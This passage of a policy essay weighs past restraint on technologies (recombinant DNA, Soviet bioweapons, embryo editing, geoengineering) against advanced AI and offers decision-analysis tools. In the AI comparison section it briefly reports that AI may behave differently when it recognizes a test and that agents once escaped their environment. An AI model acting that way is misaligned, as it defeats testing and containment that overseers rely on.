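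Genentech, which won the race, avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The rules were meant to prevent scientists from accidentally copying unknown and possibly dangerous genes, and Genentech's method didn't carry that risk. Yi argues that without Asilomar a different group might have won. The rules therefore favored a safer way of making insulin without preventing anyone from making it.

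Asilomar shows that people can find a workable course between building a technology immediately and never building it. It is less informative about how they would manage a technology that proved as dangerous as they feared. The pause was also short, and nobody yet had a product to sell, although Stanford applied for a patent during it.

### The secret Soviet weapons program

David Baltimore, who opened the Asilomar conference, told the participants not to discuss military uses of the new techniques. Soviet scientists attended, and one of them said at the end of the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. He may have been sincere, but his government had recently begun a huge secret program to make weapons with modern biology, including genetic engineering.

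In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and limited American research on them to defense. The military then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all joined, but the treaty has no inspection system.

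Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war and tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a treaty violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons program in 1992. The Soviet government had broken a major treaty on an enormous scale for about 17 years before other countries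 clearly knew what it was doing.

Biological weapons are the strongest example for people who distrust restraint. The United States ended its program, while the Soviet Union promised to end its own and then expanded it. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet program Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, American officials had no convincing way to show that they weren't. Some Soviet officials may therefore have believed they were keeping up with an American program that had already ended.

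The United States still had good reasons to give up its weapons. Nixon's advisers thought they had little military value for a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and feared that developing them further would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Those reasons applied whether or not the Soviet Union cheated. Vaccines might have protected people from Soviet smallpox, but American anthrax would not have. In the payoff model for races, holding back was the better choice even against a rival certain to go ahead.

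Whether the same is true of AI depends on what the cheater would gain. If a secret project could produce a system that disabled the other side's nuclear weapons, that side could not rely on them for protection, and a treaty whose violations took 17 years to expose would be useless. If the system would probably escape its makers' control, a rival's secret project would be a reason to improve detection, but not to build a second system.

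### Edited babies

Baltimore also kept genetic engineering of humans off the Asilomar agenda. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became much more practical after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA.

In 2015 scientists called for a halt to attempts to make babies with edited genes. *Trust in Science* compares their approach with the one scientists took to recombinant DNA in the 1970s, because in both cases informal discussions led to a published appeal and then a larger conference. An international summit that December concluded it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. The summit said laboratory research on embryos could continue where national laws allowed it.

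In November 2018, after a journalist found records of his trial, the Shenzhen scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not made them public. He wanted recognition, but a clinic that preferred secrecy could probably have hidden the births, since an edited child may look no different from any other.

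Other scientists did not rush to repeat He Jiankui's experiment with edited embryos. Most condemned it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he has not announced a pregnancy. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, some with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. Paul Berg, who organized the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, was among the scientists who called for a global moratorium in 2019.

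Companies have begun to test this restraint. By late 2025 several American startups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working toward editing embryos to prevent disease, and Preventive had raised about \$30 million. None had announced a pregnancy. Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do this since late 2015, but it must renew the ban regularly in the agency's budget. A company could also move to a country with weaker rules. In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies proposed a ten-year international moratorium.

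So far, most people have given up little by waiting. Couples who risk passing on a serious disease can usually screen their embryos and choose an unaffected one, so few need embryo editing. As with coal and nuclear power, a good substitute makes restraint easier. The prohibition will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe and companies can offer parents something that screening can't, such as a much lower risk of several common diseases at once.

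### How AI compares

Maas identifies several features that seem to have helped people hold back in the past. The technology needed years of work before it paid for itself, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. He thinks AI has these features only weakly or not at all. The table compares AI with the four cases on the first two of these features and on how easily outsiders could detect a violation.

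| Technology | Did early versions make money? | Could one funder stop it? | Could outsiders see a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner | No | Yes, Congress | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA in the mid-1970s | Not yet | Mostly, through NIH grants | Sometimes |
| Biological weapons | No | Only within each country | Rarely |
| Heritable genome editing | Not yet | No | Often only after a birth |
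| Advanced AI | Yes | No | Partly |

The biggest difference between these technologies and AI is money. The supersonic airliner had earned nothing, so Congress could end it by refusing one more payment. AI companies sell each new model while they develop the next, so they have customers, income and investors at every stage. The nearest parallel to AI is the insulin race, in which scientists began ignoring rules when large profits came within reach.

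AI may now differ less from these technologies in how much the public dislikes it than it did when Maas wrote in 2022. In the AI Policy Institute poll described earlier, far more voters chose a ban on more powerful systems than chose no regulation. But voters influence AI companies only through governments, which have to act against an industry that is already large.

A government that controls the supply of the most advanced computer chips can set conditions on their use, much as the NIH did with its grants. Such control is possible because only a few companies can make these chips or the machines that produce them. The conditions would also apply to private companies, whereas the NIH rules did not bind firms that paid for their own research.

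The chips a large AI project needs also make it easier to find than a biological weapons program. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, but satellites can find the biggest AI data centers. Satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would also need the other checks described earlier, many of which are still unproven.

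This visibility may not last, because an AI project that needed far fewer chips could be as easy to hide as a laboratory. An agreement would therefore be easier to check if governments made it while the most capable systems still needed enormous data centers.

AI developers could copy the Asilomar method of matching precautions to risk and relaxing them as evidence comes in, but they would find containment harder. Brenner's colleagues could weaken a strain of bacteria and then measure how many survived outside the laboratory. A capable AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped their intended environment once. A period without accidents would be weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for recombinant DNA.

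Delays also vary widely in length. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments for seven months, and countries have mostly kept heritable genome editing out of clinics for about a decade. Amodei wants only an extra year or two to study today's models, and people have held back other technologies for longer than that. These two cases are not evidence that governments could ban superintelligence for a century.

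## How to test a claimed forced choice

Past decisions show that people sometimes had options they overlooked, but they can't show whether a new decision is forced. Someone who hears that there is no alternative can check by asking six questions:

1. Do the listed options cover every possibility?
2. For whom is each missing option closed?
3. What might happen if we decline, and how likely is each outcome?
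4. At what probability would the recommendation change?
5. What would we learn by waiting?
6. What evidence would reopen an option that somebody has dismissed?

### Why ask each question

The easiest way to check a list of options is to write down the proposal's negation, such as "do not launch this year", and then list the different things people could do instead. Any option missing from the original list must fall under the negation. The checker can then cross out any option that is infeasible or clearly worse than another.

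An option closed to a company, such as signing a treaty, may be open to its government, and the company can ask the government to take it. It also helps to ask who would act first. "Humanity should stop" is not yet an option for anyone, because nobody has said which government would make an offer, or to whom.

A range of outcomes should replace a certain baseline, because the comparison can come out differently. Suppose a company thinks that launching its system carries a 35% risk of disaster. Its chief executive says that a reckless rival will otherwise launch first, with a 50% risk. If that were certain, launching would be the better choice. But the company's analysts think that three things could happen if it holds back:

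| If the company holds back | Probability | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches soon | 35% | 5% |
| A careful rival launches | 35% | 15% |
| A reckless rival launches | 30% | 50% |

The overall risk from holding back is 22%, so launching would make a disaster more likely.

The analysts may be wrong about the reckless rival, so the company should work out how wrong they would have to be. Let $r$ be the chance that a reckless rival launches. If the other two outcomes remain equally likely, their average risk is 10%, and the two choices are equally dangerous when

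$$0.10(1-r)+0.50r=0.35,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r=62.5\%$$

Two directors who put $r$ at 20% and 50% can stop arguing about it, because they should both vote to hold back. If they instead put it at 50% and 75%, their disagreement affects the decision, so the company should try to find out more about its rivals.

Anyone who wants to wait should say what they expect to learn, by when, and what they would do differently as a result. Otherwise the delay has no option value. Opponents of waiting should say what would be lost by waiting and when the opportunity would end.

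People who dismiss an option should also say what would change their minds, so that others can look for that evidence or try to create those conditions. In January 2026, Amodei called a slowdown untenable, partly because nobody could enforce one on authoritarian countries. Better verification would weaken that objection. If nothing would change someone's mind, they are rejecting the option on principle, and they should say so instead of calling it impossible.

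### How many options people miss

People are bad at listing their own options. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, reported five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the people making them. In one, people thought of fewer than half of their alternatives, and those they missed were on average as good as those they found. They did better when they used their objectives as prompts. An official might think of a test ban by asking "How can we avoid being attacked with this weapon?" instead of "Should we build this weapon?", which can only be answered yes or no.

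People also overlook their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people consider too few kinds of objective and don't think hard enough about each kind. Showing them category names helped, as did challenging them to do better while warning them that they had missed something important. A similar warning might help a committee more than asking "Any other options?"

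Managers often consider only one option. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) examined 356 decisions in American and Canadian organizations, on matters such as new products, staffing and equipment. Nutt interviewed the people involved and checked two years later whether the organization was still using what they had chosen. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. When they did, the success rate was 70%, compared with 56% otherwise.

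In one of Nutt's cases, an air-conditioning company spent eight years trying to develop a part for a solar heat pump. The chief executive never looked for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and dropped the project only when falling energy prices removed the reason for it.

These figures are correlations, so they don't show that extra options caused the success. Managers with more time or support may have found it easier to look for options and to carry out their decisions. Nutt's main measure of success was whether the organization put a decision to use, so a foolish merger counted as a success if the companies completed it. The decisions were also routine, and a national government choosing whether to build a dangerous technology may behave differently.

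Popular accounts often give more dramatic numbers. *How more options can help make better decisions faster* cites Nutt for failure rates of 52% with one option and 32% with several, but his 1999 figures imply 44% and 30%. In an interview, *Making great decisions* (2015), the business professor Chip Heath mentions a study in which the share of very good decisions was six times higher when teams considered two alternatives. However, the leaders in that study all worked at a single technology firm and were rating decisions they had made ten years earlier.

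### The reversal test

Even with a full list of options, people may choose badly because of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test*. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, the test is to ask them whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels have that property, so they should explain why this one does.

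The main example is a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Critics fear that people would become bored, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons. But few of them would want to make people less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were already at exactly the right level.

A defender of the status quo can sometimes explain the coincidence. Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies, since those with much larger or smaller hearts would have been less likely to survive. Bostrom and Ord find this explanation less convincing for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands on the mind and evolution favored reproduction over well-being. A change can also cost more than it is worth. The metric system is better than American units, for example, but the United States might still be right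 not to switch. Finally, a change might risk large losses for small gains.

Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" to deal with these replies. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and causes everyone mild brain damage. Scientists can't remove it, but they have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and people start becoming more intelligent than they were before the accident. Almost nobody would add more poison to prevent this. But if the higher level is worth keeping, it was probably worth reaching by gene therapy even without the accident. Anyone who refuses to add the poison has already taken the risks and the burdens of adjusting into account.

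The test has limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord point out. It works only for quantities that can go up or down by degrees, and it is less reliable for large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best level. With more than two options, one has to compare them in pairs. The test also doesn't always favor change. For example, making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit.

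The poison example also compares only consequences. Someone might object to poisoning a water supply because harming people is wrong, whatever they think about the best level of intelligence. A person who can't explain why the present level is good may still be right, since customs and institutions can work well for reasons nobody has written down. Failing the test is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't prove change would be better.

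The reversal test is useful for arguments about the speed of AI development. Someone who opposes slowing down should say whether speeding up would be good. Mechanize's founders think it would, so they pass the test. Someone who opposes both has to explain why competition between companies has happened to produce the best speed. The test is much less useful for deciding whether to launch a superintelligence at all, because that isn't a small change in a quantity.

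### Solar geoengineering: arming the future

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. The best-known method is to spray sulfate particles into the stratosphere, which would imitate the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen revived interest in the idea in 2006 because he thought efforts to cut carbon dioxide emissions had been "grossly unsuccessful".

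Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out a popular argument for researching it. His version has nine steps, which can be shortened to five:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much more soon.
2. A future generation may therefore have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe.
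3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad.
4. People won't be able to choose it unless scientists start serious research soon.
5. So scientists should start now.

The emergency in this argument is probably decades away, so people can still try to prevent it or prepare for it in other ways. Gardiner suggests a crash program to make clean energy very cheap by 2030, a reserve of solar panels for rapid use, and an international program to help climate refugees. Supporters of research can reply that governments could do all three and also study geoengineering.

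In *The case for climate engineering research*, Betz (2011) laid out the argument's assumptions to see which objections damage it. Betz and Cacean's later reconstruction, in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*, has three main premises: it is desirable to have the technology ready, research is the only way to get it ready, and the research has negligible side effects. A reserve of solar panels can't replace research if the aim is to have geoengineering ready. Gardiner's alternatives matter because they might remove the need to have geoengineering ready.

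People who say that "we" may be forced to choose also treat two generations as one. The present generation can still cut emissions, while the generation facing the catastrophe can't go back and do so.

Another question is who could carry out geoengineering. Some economists have argued that it would be cheap enough for one country or company to do alone, which makes it sound inevitable. Gardiner doubts that major countries would let somebody else change their climate. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. But Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from geoengineering, while rules lag behind.

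Supporters of research can fairly reply that nobody can guarantee geoengineering will never be used, as Legal Planet's *arguments over solar geoengineering research* (2021) points out. Even a country that would never use it might therefore want to know how a rival's program would affect its own rainfall.

The catastrophe is also uncertain. According to *Solar Radiation Management*, an October 2026 memo from the French research institute Ifri, the UN Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5°C in the coming years and perhaps to peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. Future generations would be much more likely to face the emergency at 3.6°C than at 2.2°C.

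Research could also make the emergency more likely, if politicians decide that they needn't cut emissions because a quick remedy is on the way. Gardiner warns that the argument could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that without research there is a 20% chance of an emergency that would do 100 units of harm, and that research would allow people to reduce the harm to 60. The research is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of an emergency above

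$$\frac{0.20\times 100}{60}\approx 33\%$$

If research would reduce the harm only to 90, a rise from 20% to just over 22% would cancel the benefit. Supporters and opponents therefore need to estimate how well geoengineering would work and how much politicians would relax. Climate models can help only with the first estimate.

Waiting without doing research would teach people little about whether geoengineering works. Some scientists support research because they expect it to show that no good method exists. Gardiner doubts that research would stop so easily after bad results. People like to justify money they have already spent, and institutes that exist to study a technology have a reason to promote it. Funders could respond by paying for research in stages and stating in advance which results would end it. But small tests can't show what decades of spraying would do to the whole climate,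 so some uncertainty would remain until somebody used the method on a large scale.

New evidence can make a dismissed option worth reconsidering. In 2006 Crutzen called the hope of decisive emission cuts "a pious wish". Solar power has since become about 90% cheaper, so the cheap clean energy that Gardiner proposed is now partly available. But global emissions reached a record high in 2025, so Crutzen may have been right to doubt governments.

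Opponents of geoengineering should also say what would change their minds. *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a leading scientist argued in September 2026 for treating geoengineering as a serious option. Better evidence of safety might persuade someone who fears droughts, but it would not persuade someone who thinks trying to control the planet's climate is arrogant, an objection Gardiner takes seriously.

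### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Governments and investors are already funding research into ways of cooling the planet. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to such research, including small outdoor experiments, and the startup Stardust Solutions raised \$60 million to develop its own particles. The remaining choices are how much research to do, who should control it and whether to allow commercial development.

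In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more open but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding for such work. Joshua Elliott, whose program organized the meeting, thinks the world is past every reasonable point at which its present approach could work. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, two leaders of a nonprofit working on solar geoengineering governance write that they left with mixed feelings about the field's direction.

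Some planners already use several forecasts instead of one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) describes four scenarios for 2036, each with different political, commercial and geopolitical conditions. European officials can use them to check whether a proposed rule would work in more than one future.

### How the choice could become forced

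A future generation could run out of good options. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so cutting emissions can stop further warming but can't quickly reverse it. If people needed to cool the planet within a few years, perhaps to prevent widespread crop failures, solar geoengineering might be the only method fast enough. They could still choose how much to cool and how to help people who were harmed, but it would be too late to make the emission cuts that earlier generations had rejected.

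Using geoengineering could then force another choice. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide remains. If people suddenly stopped spraying, the warming that the particles had masked would return so fast that it might do more damage than if they had never sprayed. Gardiner reports that many scientists think people would, after a while, effectively have to continue indefinitely.

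They could also stop gradually, but this would take a long time if the particles were offsetting a lot of warming. Suppose that greenhouse gas levels have stopped rising and that people can cope with 0.2°C of warming per decade. Phasing out 0.5°C of artificial cooling would then take 25 years, and phasing out 2°C would take a century. Anyone who proposes to start should therefore say how large the program will be and how it will end.

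Gardiner thinks people who cause an emergency owe its victims more than a bad option. If the present generation leaves its descendants to choose between geoengineering and catastrophe, it may also owe them compensation and help for refugees. He compares the argument for geoengineering research to the reasoning of a family that expects climate chaos and takes its children out of school to train them to fight for food. Fighting might be better than starving, but the family would be neglecting its responsibility to help prevent the chaos. Similarly, an AI company in a race may say truthfully that it has no time to slow down, which may be a good reason for what it does next but doesn't excuse its part in speeding up the race.

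### What the questions cost

Looking for options takes time and can become a way of avoiding a decision. As James argued, leaving a question open is also a choice. Suppose another month of searching has a 10% chance of finding an option that is better by 50 units, but the delay would lose 8 units. The expected gain is only 5 units, so the search should stop. A pilot whose engines have failed should stop looking much sooner than a government planning for 2050.

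Searching for other options doesn't always slow people down much. Kathleen Eisenhardt found that the Silicon Valley teams that made the fastest decisions also considered a lot of information (described in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013). Heath, who cites her study, thinks that teams with only one option waste time hesitating over it. But a company can often compare several products in a week, whereas governments may need years to find out whether a treaty is possible.

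An imagined third option can be as misleading as a false dilemma. A politician who dislikes both emission cuts and climate catastrophe may favor geoengineering as a painless way to avoid both, although nobody has shown that it would work safely on a large scale. In the AI debate, "build it, but safely" is an option only if somebody knows how, or can find out in time.

Anyone who proposes a new option should answer the same questions about it as about the old ones, including who would carry it out and what would happen if it failed. Suppose the best option on the original list is worth 20, and somebody suggests another that would be worth 80 if it worked and −100 if it didn't. The new option is better only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of working. If its supporters can't make a case for odds that good, the decision-maker should choose from the original list.
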